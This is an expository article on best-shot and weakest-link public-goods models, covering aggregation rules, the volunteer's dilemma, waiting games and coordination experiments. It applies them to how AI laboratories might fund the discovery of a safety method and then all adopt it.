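# Public goods that one actor can discover and every actor must adopt: best-shot and weakest-link models and their application to AI safety

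## How separate efforts add up to a public good

Best-shot and weakest-link models are economic models of public goods, in which several people, firms or countries each decide how much to contribute to something they will all share. In a best-shot model only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it. In a weakest-link model only the smallest counts, as when the sea comes in over the lowest stretch of a dyke. Economists have studied these models since the early 1980s and have applied them to flood defence, disease control, counter-terrorism and environmental treaties. The models are also relevant to AI safety, because one laboratory might find a method that prevents a dangerous failure, but every laboratory that builds AI systems would have to use it.

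### The basic terms

A public good is a good from which nobody can exclude anyone else and which one person's use does not diminish. National defence is the usual example. A loaf of bread has neither property, since the baker can refuse to hand it over and whoever eats it leaves none for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists fire protection as a local public good, defence as a national one and measures against climate change as a global one. According to the entry, the boundaries between public goods and other kinds of goods are neither sharp nor fixed.

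Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as when a household watches the town's fireworks from its window but gives nothing to the collection that pays for them.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. If everybody drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right gains nothing and risks a crash. Everybody driving on the right is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one, and the actors may not like the one they are in.

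Backward induction means solving a game from its last stage to its first. For example, villagers deciding in autumn whether to buy a snowplough should first work out whether anyone would drive it in January. If no one would, they should not buy it.

A small example shows how free riding can lead to an equilibrium in which people give too little. Two neighbours each have an income of 12. Each gives part of it to a shared good and keeps the rest, and her satisfaction is the amount she keeps multiplied by the level of the good. Suppose that level is the sum of the two gifts. If both give 4, the level is 8, each keeps 8, and each has a satisfaction of 64. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only her own gift. Giving 5 would bring her 7 × 9 = 63, and giving 3 would bring her 9 × 7 = 63. If both gave 6, each would have a satisfaction of 6 × 12 = 72. But either could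 then raise hers to 9 × 9 = 81 by cutting her gift to 3, so this better outcome is not an equilibrium.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

The neighbours' gifts simply added up, and for a long time most public-goods theory assumed that all gifts do. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that this is only one possibility. He gave the name "social composition function" to the rule that turns separate contributions into the level everyone enjoys. Later writers mostly call it the aggregation technology. Write g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the contributions of n actors and G for the resulting level. Hirshleifer set two further rules beside the sum:

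- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Weakest link: G = min(g₁, g₂, … gₙ)
- Best shot: G = max(g₁, g₂, … gₙ)

Hirshleifer's best-known example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is Anarchia, a low-lying island where the sea may rise. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own piece of coast. The whole island floods once the water tops the lowest dyke, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dyke. A chain works the same way if each member of a community looks after one link. Brooks also repeats examples from the economist Simon Vicary, including a convoy that can go no faster than its slowest ship. For the best-shot rule, Hirshleifer imagined a community with a single overwhelming prize that any member's effort might win. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the version most relevant here, in which the greatest research effort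 achieves the breakthrough and everyone has it.

Take three contributors who give 1, 4 and 7 units, and then let one of them add a unit.

| Contributions | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 5, 7 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Under the sum, an extra unit raises the level by the same amount whoever adds it. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contributor can raise the level, and 9 of the 12 units in the top row add nothing to it. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution, 7, sets the level, and the other 5 units add nothing. The middle contributor's effort counts only under the sum.

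These differences change the incentive to free ride. With a sum, somebody else's gift can replace mine. With a minimum, nobody gets anything if I give nothing. With a maximum, one good effort by somebody else makes mine pointless. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the usual shortfall, voluntary provision falls short by less under the weakest-link rule and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments where people chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

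Hirshleifer's 1983 article drew its diagram of the weakest-link case for two people, A and B, with the wrong shape. Under a strict minimum, A gains nothing from B's extra height once B has passed A, so A's indifference curves (lines joining outcomes that A likes equally) must be vertical in the region where A would ever choose to be. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) corrected the diagram to show each person matching the other up to a personal ceiling. The 1983 article's argument still holds after the correction.

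Brooks raises a harder objection, about the island itself. Suppose Anarchia is a square and two people own half each. A wants a high dyke, and B wants a low one or none. A can also build along the internal border, enclosing his own land. He then pays for three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, and B's negligence can no longer flood his land. The two now have different levels of protection, and the lowest dyke on the island no longer determines A's. Brooks is right, so the weakest-link model fits only where no actor can buy separate protection from the others' failures, or where such protection costs too much to be worth buying.

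### Between the extremes

Few real goods follow a strict minimum or a strict maximum, so Arce and Sandler prefer milder versions of Hirshleifer's two rules. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the most effect at the margin, but larger ones still help a little. In pest control, one of their examples, a farmer gains something by spraying more than the neighbours do, but each extra amount helps less. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution has the most effect, but the others still add something. Their example is polio, which has two vaccines, Jonas Salk's inactivated one and Albert Sabin's oral one, and the second-best effort also brought benefits.

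Hirshleifer's correction gives one way to write down such cases, as a weighted sum in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the result is the plain sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the result is the weakest link. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest give cases in between. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, our three contributors produce 1 + 2 + 1.75 = 4.75.

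Richard Cornes took a different route in his 1993 article "Dyke Maintenance and Other Stories", and he and Roger Hartley worked it out in full fourteen years later. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that economists know from the theory of production, the CES function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, which means that a single fixed number governs how readily one contributor's effort can replace another's:

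G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are fixed weights, which we can set to 1. When the exponent ρ (rho) is 1, the formula is the plain sum. As ρ grows without limit, the formula approaches the best shot, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the weakest link. For example, if the contributions are 7, 4 and 1 and ρ is 10, their tenth powers are about 282 million, about one million and 1. The largest makes up nearly all of the total, so the tenth root of the total is almost exactly 7. If ρ is −10, the smallest contribution dominates instead, because the 1 stays at 1 while the 4 shrinks to about a millionth, and the result is almost exactly 1.

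The next table shows the level of the good when the contributions are 1, 4 and 7, and how fast that level rises when one contributor adds a little more.

| ρ | Level G | Effect of the 1-unit contributor | Effect of the 4-unit contributor | Effect of the 7-unit contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
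| 2 | 8.12 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Effects can be compared along a row, but the levels in different rows are not on a common scale. At ρ = −1, for instance, three equal gifts of 3 produce a level of only 1. The good is of the weaker-link kind when ρ is below 1 and of the better-shot kind when ρ is above 1.

Cornes and Hartley's main finding is that the game behaves differently on either side of ρ = 1. For ρ below 1 (except zero, which needs separate treatment), it has a unique Nash equilibrium. This result assumes that people want more of both the private and the public good as they grow richer and, for negative ρ, that the first sliver of the public good is worth any price to them. The proof looks at each contributor's share in producing G. In equilibrium, the shares must add up to one. As G rises, the shares all move in the same direction, so they can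 add up to one at only one level of G. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006), the working version of the article, also covers a broader formula in which each contributor has their own exponent.

When ρ is above 1, a contributor's best response no longer changes smoothly as the others give more. She gives a substantial amount until the others' provision reaches a critical level, and nothing beyond that level. There are then typically several equilibria, which differ in who contributes. Cornes and Hartley show, for one common family of preferences and a large enough ρ, that if a group of contributors can sustain an equilibrium, so can any smaller group drawn from it, and the smaller group supplies more of the good.

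At ρ = −1, the two neighbours with incomes of 12 have only one equilibrium that provides any of the good, and in it each gives 4. At ρ = 2, giving 4 each is no longer an equilibrium. The level would be about 5.7 and each would score about 45, but either could score 48 by giving nothing and relying on the other's 4. There are instead two equilibria, in each of which one neighbour gives 6 and scores 36 while the other gives nothing and scores 72. Each would prefer the other to be the giver, and nothing in the game determines which of them it will be.

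Cornes and Hartley's condition for uniqueness on the weaker-link side covers only equilibria in which the level of the good is positive. When ρ is negative, a single contribution of zero makes G zero. If my neighbour gives nothing, my own gift adds nothing, so both of us giving nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness also requires contributions that can vary smoothly. Arce and Sandler study a weaker-link game in which two players each give 0, 1 or 2 whole units at a cost of 2 per unit, and they find seven equilibria. These include both giving nothing, both giving 2, and cases in which one gives more than the other. When they make the benefits of extra units fall off faster, only two equilibria remain. In each, one player gives one unit and the other gives nothing, as one would expect with a better-shot good. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the steps in which players can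 contribute and the speed of diminishing returns, as well as on the aggregation rule.

### One goal, several rules

Todd Sandler, partly with Daniel Arce, applied these rules to international affairs. Economists already classified public goods by whether one can exclude users and whether use depletes the good, and international economists added how far the benefits spread. In a 2002 monograph on regional public goods, Arce and Sandler describe the aggregation rule as a third dimension of publicness. This dimension matters in practice because goods that are alike on the others may need quite different policies. Sandler (2006) applies this argument to military alliances, counter-terrorism and efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

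*Global Public Goods* (Sandler, 2023), presented to the United Nations, includes more rules than Hirshleifer's version. Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Containing an outbreak such as Ebola depends on a weighted sum, in which some countries' efforts count for more than others'. Keeping a global network working is a weakest-link task. A tsunami warning system follows a threshold rule, because it brings no benefit until total contributions pass a certain amount. Diverting a comet is a best-shot task. Sandler gives a forecast and some advice for each rule. For weakest-link goods, he recommends building capacity in the countries that lag. For best-shot goods, he looks to a rich or dominant country, and he warns of a coordination problem if several countries could each do the job.

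Some goods follow more than one of these rules, and health is the clearest case. In their monograph, Arce and Sandler list a cure for malaria as a purely public good, since once somebody found one it would be accessible worldwide. They treat immunisation separately. It protects a population only when enough people take part, and they put the critical mass at about 90 per cent of children at school entry for mumps and 95 per cent for measles. Immunising one population therefore looks more like a threshold than a weakest link. Eradicating a disease worldwide comes much closer to a weakest link, because one country with too few vaccinations can keep the disease alive for all the others. Developing a polio vaccine needed Salk or Sabin, while eradicating polio needs every country, so classifying polio control under a single rule would get one of those steps wrong.

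A two-stage good is a public good that needs both a discovery and its adoption. In the discovery stage, actors decide whether to fund the search for a method that all of them could use, and one success is enough. In the adoption stage, each producer decides whether to take on the burden of using the method, and the producer who does least sets the level of protection for everyone. The same actor may be a possible discoverer in the first stage and a possible laggard in the second. Because adoption comes last, anyone deciding whether to fund the search has to consider who would use the result.

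## Discovery: why one success is enough and why nobody may pay for it

Suppose each of five laboratories would gain 10 from a new safety method, and any one of them could find it for certain by spending 4. Once one laboratory finds it, all five can use it, and we assume for now that they all would, at no further cost.

### One payer, but which one?

If nobody else pays, a laboratory gets 10 − 4 = 6 by paying and nothing by waiting. It gets the full 10 by waiting if another laboratory pays. The game has five pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which no laboratory chooses at random. In each, one laboratory pays and the other four wait, for a total payoff of 6 + 4 × 10 = 46, but every laboratory would prefer to be one of those that wait.

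Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, study jobs that nobody wants but somebody has to do, such as getting up at night for a crying baby. Even when people's costs and benefits differ, anyone may be the volunteer, as long as each person would rather do the job than leave it undone. They conclude that a model this simple cannot identify who will volunteer.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, lets actors choose how much effort to make, which brings out a further problem. His subject is the reliability of computer systems, but the model fits research just as well. Two actors make efforts x₁ and x₂, the larger effort determines the chance of success P, and actor i receives

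vᵢ × P(max(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢxᵢ

where vᵢ is what success is worth to that actor and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. Extra effort always raises P, but by less and less. Varian's answer is that only one actor contributes, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c. That actor need not be the cheapest provider. Somebody who cares a great deal about success may have the higher ratio even though somebody else could do the same work for less, and then, as Varian puts it, the "wrong" agent does it.

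For example, suppose a small laboratory values success at 4 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while a large one values success at 18 and pays 2 per unit. If x units of effort give a x/(1 + x) chance of success, one unit gives 50 per cent and two give 67 per cent. The ratio of value to unit cost is 4 for the small laboratory and 9 for the large one. Working alone, the small laboratory would choose 1 unit of effort and the large one 2.

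| Who works | Effort | Chance of success | Small laboratory gets | Large laboratory gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 2 | 67% | 2.67 | 8.00 | 10.67 |
| Small laboratory | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Small laboratory, at the level best for both together | 3.69 | 79% | −0.54 | 14.16 | 13.62 |

The top row is the equilibrium that Varian describes, but the middle row is also an equilibrium. If the small laboratory is already making 1 unit of effort, the large one gets 9 by doing nothing and would get only 8 by making 2 units of effort itself. Jhang-Li (2006), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a set of lecture slides on Varian's paper, gives the general condition. The actor with the lower ratio can end up making the effort whenever the other would rather rely on that smaller effort than make its own larger one. Varian's claim that the highest ratio determines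 who makes the effort is therefore too strong for the best-shot case. Chowdhury (2016) finds something similar in a contest where a group's strongest single effort counts for the whole group. There is always an equilibrium in which a member who values winning most is the active one, but in some cases those members free ride completely on somebody who values it less.

Neither equilibrium in the table is good. In one, the laboratory with higher costs does the work, and in the other, the laboratory with lower costs does too little. The bottom row would be best for the two together, but the small laboratory would be worse off, so it will not choose that outcome on its own.

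The order of moves can determine which laboratory does the work. If the large laboratory moves first and visibly does nothing, the small one's best reply is to work, and the large one gets a payoff of 9. If the small laboratory moves first, it does nothing and leaves the work to the large one. Varian points out that moving first is always an advantage here, and that the actor with the lower ratio should move first if the goal is the highest reliability. In the example, this order raises the chance of success from 50 to 67 per cent.

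Varian also proposes fining the lowest-cost provider if the search fails, by an amount equal to the loss that failure causes the others. A fine of 18 gives the small laboratory the whole group's stake in success, so working alone it would choose 3.69 units. Varian derives the fine for the case where efforts add up and treats the best-shot case as equivalent, but the two are not quite the same. If the large laboratory is already doing 2 units, the small one cannot add the difference and would have to do all 3.69 units itself. It would rather risk the fine, so the equilibrium in which the higher-cost large laboratory does the work survives.

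### When nobody knows whose turn it is

If the five identical laboratories cannot talk or take turns, they have no way to pick one of the five pure equilibria. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation and connected it with "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for what happens when many people see an emergency and each leaves it to the others. Diekmann notes that, unlike other social traps, this game has no dominant strategy (a choice that is best whatever the others do, such as defecting in the prisoner's dilemma). A player should volunteer if nobody else will and wait if somebody else will.

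There is exactly one equilibrium in which identical actors all behave alike, and in it each of them leaves the decision to chance. Let n be the number of actors, v the value of the discovery to each, F its cost, and q the probability that any one of them waits. An actor who pays gets v − F for certain. An actor who waits gets v unless all n − 1 others wait as well, so its expected payoff is v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). People are willing to randomise only between options that are equally good for them, which gives

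v − F = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), and so q = (F/v)^(1/(n−1))

The discovery fails to happen if all n actors wait, and the chance of that is

qⁿ = (F/v)^(n/(n−1))

For v = 10 and F = 4, the results are as follows.

| Actors | Each one pays with chance | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | More than one pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 41% | 27% |
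| 10 | 10% | 36% | 39% | 25% |

As the group grows, each member becomes less likely to pay, and this outweighs the larger number of possible payers. The chance of failure therefore rises towards F/v, which is 40 per cent here.

Diekmann stresses how little this equilibrium yields. Each actor can expect only v − F, which is what it would get by simply paying. For five laboratories the total is 5 × 6 = 30, compared with 46 in the pure equilibrium, where one pays and the others know it. Overspending explains almost none of the gap, since the five spend an average total of 4.1, compared with 4 in the pure equilibrium. The gap arises because two or more laboratories sometimes pay for the same discovery, and about a third of the time none pays. A reliable way of choosing the payer, even by lot, would recover nearly all of the loss without increasing the research budget.

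The mixed equilibrium is less plausible when actors have different costs. Suppose two actors both value the discovery at 10, but one could make it for 2 and the other for 6. The low-cost actor is indifferent between paying and waiting only if the high-cost actor pays 80 per cent of the time, while the high-cost actor is indifferent only if the low-cost actor pays 40 per cent of the time. In this equilibrium, the actor with three times the cost pays twice as often, which is a poor guide to what two such firms would do.

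### Waiting for somebody else

Each laboratory can wait to see whether another pays for the discovery, and pay later if none does. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed this waiting game for people who value a good equally but have different, private costs of providing it. Everyone goes without the good while they wait, and someone with a low cost saves little by waiting for another to pay. In equilibrium, people with higher costs are therefore willing to wait longer, and the person with the lowest cost pays.

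Delay therefore selects the provider with the lowest cost, which the one-day game did not do. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg call it a coordination device. In the contests between groups that they study, several members may make an effort if all must act at once, and all but the largest effort is wasted. If members can wait and do not all move at the same moment, only the one with the lowest cost acts. The drawback is that everyone goes without the good during the delay.

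How long the laboratories would wait depends on a condition that Bulow (2004) gives for two players who fight over a prize. In an equilibrium where both hold out for a while, each must be indifferent between giving up now and holding out a moment longer. The cost of waiting that moment must therefore equal the prize multiplied by the chance that the other gives up during it. For our laboratories, the prize is avoiding the bill of 4. If they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, putting off payment costs a laboratory 0.6 a year, because it delays a net gain of 6. The laboratory is then indifferent if its rivals, taken together, pay at a rate of 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 a year.

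With two laboratories, each pays at that rate, so their combined rate is 0.30 a year and the average wait is 3.3 years. With five, the rates of any four must add up to 0.15, so the combined rate for all five is about 0.19 and the average wait is 5.3 years. Delay destroys 25 per cent of the discovery's value with two laboratories and 35 per cent with five, and the loss approaches 40 per cent as the group grows.

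That is F/v again, the same limit as for the chance that nobody pays in the one-day game, and for the same reason. Any laboratory could pay at once and have 6, and in equilibrium it can expect no more than that. In a very large group hardly anyone ever pays, so the other 4 of the 10 must be lost to failure or delay. Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, proves a more general result for large societies whose members share the same cost but do not know how much the others value the good. The share of value lost to delay tends to the cost divided by the highest value that any member could have, however the other values are distributed.

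Bilodeau and Slivinski object that Bliss and Nalebuff's model does not settle who volunteers. A waiting game with no time limit has infinitely many equilibria, including one for each player in which that player volunteers immediately. They get a definite answer by adding a deadline. For example, a discovery might bring each of two laboratories 1 a month and become worthless after twelve months, with one laboratory able to make it for 3 and the other for 5. The high-cost laboratory needs at least five months of use to cover its cost, so it will never pay after month 7. The low-cost one is willing to pay until month 9. Once month 7 has passed, the low-cost laboratory knows that the other will not pay, so it pays immediately. Shortly before month 7, the high-cost laboratory can foresee this and waits, so the low-cost one has no reason to delay. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date,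 so the low-cost laboratory pays on the first day.

In general, the volunteer is the one who would still find the job worthwhile at the latest date. If everyone discounts the future at a rate r and the game ends at T, that date is

t = T − (1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1))

where B is the ratio of benefit to cost. Other things equal, the person with the highest ratio volunteers, or the most impatient one, or the one who will enjoy the benefit longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski draw the moral for university departments that professors close to retirement are less likely to volunteer as chair.

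This argument rules out delay, but it depends on everyone knowing everyone else's costs, benefits and deadline. Research organisations rarely know these things about each other, so Li's version, in which values are private, seems closer to their situation. In Li's version, a player may value the good at less than its cost and so never pay for it. The longer a player waits, the more convinced the others become that this player will never pay, and provision slows down. Players also start being willing to pay at different times. At most one might pay at the very start, and some will not pay until a later date, however much they value the good.

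A player's reputation also affects when it pays. If the others believe that a player is likely to value the good highly, they expect it to pay soon, so they wait longer themselves. This makes waiting less attractive for that player, who then pays earlier than one who values the good just as much but is believed to value it less. So a laboratory that often says how much it wants a problem solved may end up paying for the solution itself.

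All of this assumes that discovery is a burden. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that enough perks, such as prestige or higher pay, make it easy to find a volunteer. They also consider people who care how the job gets done. These preferences make no difference if each person would still rather leave the job to anyone else than do it. But someone who dislikes how the likely volunteer would do it may step forward first to prevent that, and then the waiting game no longer applies. Both motives are common in research. A discoverer can win a patent or a prize, and a firm may want the common method to suit its own products.

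### Attempts that can fail

So far, whoever pays for a discovery gets it. Real searches fail, and this changes what counts as waste. If actor i's attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent of each other, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent with two attempts and 87.5 per cent with three. The second attempt therefore adds 25 percentage points and the third adds 12.5, whereas a second payer adds nothing when success is certain.

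In this version of the five-laboratory example, the discovery is worth 10 to each laboratory, an attempt costs 4, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The discovery is worth 50 to the group, so the first attempt is worth 25, the second 12.5, the third 6.25 and the fourth about 3.1. The fourth is worth less than it costs, so the group should pay for three. Each laboratory counts only its own 10, so a first attempt is worth 5 to it and a second only 2.5, which is less than the cost. In every pure equilibrium, one laboratory tries and four wait, and the discovery happens half the time instead of the seven times in eight that three attempts would achieve. Choosing who pays was the only problem when success was certain, but when it is uncertain the laboratories can agree on who pays and still make far too few attempts.

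If the chance of success falls to 30 per cent, an attempt is worth only 3 to the laboratory that makes it, less than it costs, so nobody tries. Waiting is the best choice whatever the others do, which turns the volunteer's dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the group would gain from paying for four attempts, which would have a 76 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Voluntary discovery therefore does worst on long shots, and taking turns will not fix that unless the laboratories also share the cost.

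An actor can often choose how likely its own attempt is to succeed. *Redundancy and Reliability* models a team that monitors a system, where each member can spend more to make a personal failure less likely. The larger the team, the higher the chance of failure each member accepts. For example, suppose each halving of a member's own chance of failure costs the same amount, and one person working alone would accept a 10 per cent risk. Two people who behave alike would each accept 32 per cent, and five would each accept 63 per cent. The chance that everyone fails stays at 10 per cent, so the extra people add no safety. Five people who took each other's losses into account would reduce that chance to 2 per cent.

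*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) applies a similar model to voters, who can learn something if at least one person in their network finds it out. The chance of success rises smoothly with effort, and people are expected to make less effort than would guarantee success.

When attempts are independent, the chance that everyone fails is the product of the individual chances of failure, so the logarithms of those chances add up. Each attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by its own fraction, whoever makes it. In Hirshleifer's terms, the discovery that comes from an uncertain search is a best-shot good, but the efforts behind it combine much more like an ordinary sum.

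All this depends on the attempts being independent. If three laboratories try the same idea and it is wrong, all three fail. When that idea has an even chance of being right, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 50 per cent. It rises to 87.5 per cent if they try three unrelated ideas, each with an even chance of success. Parallel work is therefore most useful when laboratories take different approaches, and adds almost nothing when they copy one another.

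### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer ran sequential games, which bore out Hirshleifer's prediction, and a harder version in which players submitted sealed bids at the same time. In the sealed-bid version, players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. One would expect this of a best-shot game, because the first player in a sequential game can settle who pays by doing nothing, while players who move at the same time have no such way to settle it.

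It is a little surprising that people accept such a lopsided result, because in bargaining experiments they often turn down unequal offers even though it costs them money. Economists have argued about how far a theory of behaviour has to include a sense of fairness. *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (Prasnikar and Roth, 1992) notes that the leading explanations of those bargaining results predicted markedly different behaviour in three sequential games, which made a sharp test possible. A best-shot game is useful for this because the second mover can take revenge. In the example of the two laboratories, the small one could refuse to work after the large one had done nothing. The small laboratory would then lose 1 and the large one 9. Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential results suggest that such revenge was too rare to upset the prediction.

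Unequal costs make the person with the lowest cost the obvious candidate to pay, but they do not always settle who pays. Diekmann later conjectured that people are more likely to play the equilibrium in which the low-cost player pays if it is also risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice when each player is unsure what the other will do. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues tested the conjecture in theory and in the laboratory in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, and found that it does not always hold, even when the equilibrium is risk dominant. Having an obvious candidate is evidently not enough, because the others must also be confident that the candidate sees it the same way.

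The theory predicts the effects of group size least well. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, ran the game with groups of various sizes. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. But the share of groups without any volunteer fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that it rises. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* reports the same pattern in the wider literature, with evidence for the first prediction but usually none for the second.

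Goeree and colleagues can explain the result by adding a little random noise to people's choices. If everyone has at least a 10 per cent chance of volunteering, a group of fifty will have no volunteer at most about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 40 per cent in the mixed equilibrium with our numbers. Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, suggest that this is because some people want to be the one who helps, even if they believe that somebody else would otherwise do it. Large groups can escape the dilemma if a significant minority feels this way.

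Both explanations are much less reassuring for small groups, such as the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems. If one person in ten is a keen volunteer, a random group of fifty almost certainly contains one, but a group of five has a 59 per cent chance of containing none.

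## Adoption: why one refusal can waste the discovery

Suppose one of the five laboratories has found the safety method and shared it, but using it takes staff time and computing power and may delay products. If the method protects everyone only as far as the least careful laboratory applies it, one laboratory's refusal can leave everyone unprotected even though the search succeeded.

### Matching the lowest

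Let gᵢ be how thoroughly laboratory i applies the method, and let Q be the lowest of the five levels. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, give each actor the payoff

Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(gᵢ)

so everyone benefits from the minimum but pays for its own level. In their model, an extra unit never brings more benefit than the one before and never costs less. Each actor therefore has a single preferred level, the one it would choose if all the others were certain to match it.

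Suppose that applying the method at level g costs any laboratory g²/2. Four laboratories gain 10 from each unit of Q, and the fifth gains 4. Each of the four would like every laboratory to apply the method at level 10, while the fifth would like every laboratory to apply it at level 4. The fifth is the laggard, the producer least willing or able to adopt.

| Common level | Laggard gets | Each of the other four gets | Total |
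|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 136 |
| 6 | 6 | 42 | 174 |
| 8.8 | −3.5 | 49.3 | 193.6 |
| 10 | −10 | 50 | 190 |

If all five laboratories are at level 2, one that went up to 3 would raise its cost from 2 to 4.5 for no benefit, because the minimum would still be 2. One that went down to 1 would lower Q and reduce its own payoff, from 6 to 3.5 if it were the laggard and from 18 to 9.5 if it were any other laboratory. Nobody gains by moving, so a common level of 2 is a Nash equilibrium, as is every other common level from 0 to 4. Common levels above 4 are not equilibria. At level 6, the laggard can raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by dropping to 4. The others then follow, because effort above the minimum adds cost but no protection.

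Caparrós and Finus prove this for all payoffs of the same general shape. Every common level up to the lowest preferred level is an equilibrium, and within that range everybody is better off at higher levels. Weaker-link goods have a single positive equilibrium in Cornes and Hartley's model, but a strict minimum rule produces a range of equilibria. One laboratory's effort now makes the others' effort worthwhile, up to the level each prefers, which is the reverse of the incentives in the search for the method.

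The table shows two separate losses. If the five laboratories are stuck at level 0, they miss a total gain of 136, which they could get by moving to level 4 without any of them acting against its own interest. Moving from level 4 to 8.8 would add another 57.6 but leave the laggard 11.5 worse off.

### Doubt and refusal

The first loss comes from doubt about whether others will adopt. Suppose each of five laboratories either adopts or refuses. Adopting costs a laboratory 5, and each gains 10 if all five adopt and nothing otherwise. Everybody adopting is an equilibrium, worth a net 5 to each. Nobody adopting is also an equilibrium, because a lone adopter would lose 5. A laboratory should adopt only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all four others will. If all five think the chance is lower, they all refuse and together miss a net gain of 25. This is a coordination failure,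 in which actors end up in one equilibrium although they would all prefer another.

If one laboratory's cost rises to 12, it would lose 2 by adopting even if it were certain that the others would adopt. It therefore refuses, and assurance about the others cannot change its decision. The other four can work this out, so they do not adopt either. Adoption by all five would have been worth 4 × 5 − 2 = 18 to the group, which loses all of it because one member would have lost 2.

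| Measure | Everyone's cost is 5, but they doubt each other | The laggard's cost is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to adopt | Can be enough | The laggard still loses 2 by adopting |
| A refund of 5 to each adopter if anyone refuses | Adopting is safe, and if all adopt the refund costs nothing | The laggard refuses, and the guarantor pays the other four 20 |
| A payment of 3 to one laboratory if it adopts | That laboratory needs to be only 20 per cent sure of the others | The laggard adopts if it is at least 90 per cent sure of the others |

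A payment can also overcome doubt, but it is an expensive substitute for a promise that people believe. The last row shows that a payment that barely covers the laggard's loss leaves it needing near certainty that everybody else will adopt. For the laggard to need no more confidence than the other laboratories, somebody would have to pay it 7.

Both problems get worse as the number of producers grows. A larger group is more likely to include a producer that would lose more than it gains by adopting. Doubts about whether each producer will adopt also compound. If each adopts independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them adopt is 77 per cent with five producers, 60 per cent with ten and 36 per cent with twenty.

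These figures assume that each producer adopts with probability 0.95, but a producer that knows them may change its mind. With five producers, each sees an 81 per cent chance that the other four will all adopt, well above the 50 per cent it needs. With twenty, the same 5 per cent doubt about each producer leaves only a 38 per cent chance that the other nineteen will all adopt, so every producer should refuse.

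The calculation assumes that the producers decide independently. If they all follow the same regulator or buy the method from the same supplier, they will tend to adopt or refuse together. If their decisions always matched, all of them would adopt 95 per cent of the time, however many there were. Similarity among laboratories therefore makes universal adoption more likely, although it was a disadvantage in the search for a method.

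### What groups do when everyone could gain

The best-known experiment on this kind of doubt appears in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) summarises the design and results. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played ten rounds without talking to each other. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. In most groups, the students learned only the lowest effort after each round.

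All the students had the same payoffs and would have done best if everyone had chosen 7, so no one lagged because their interests differed. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had reached the lowest effort.

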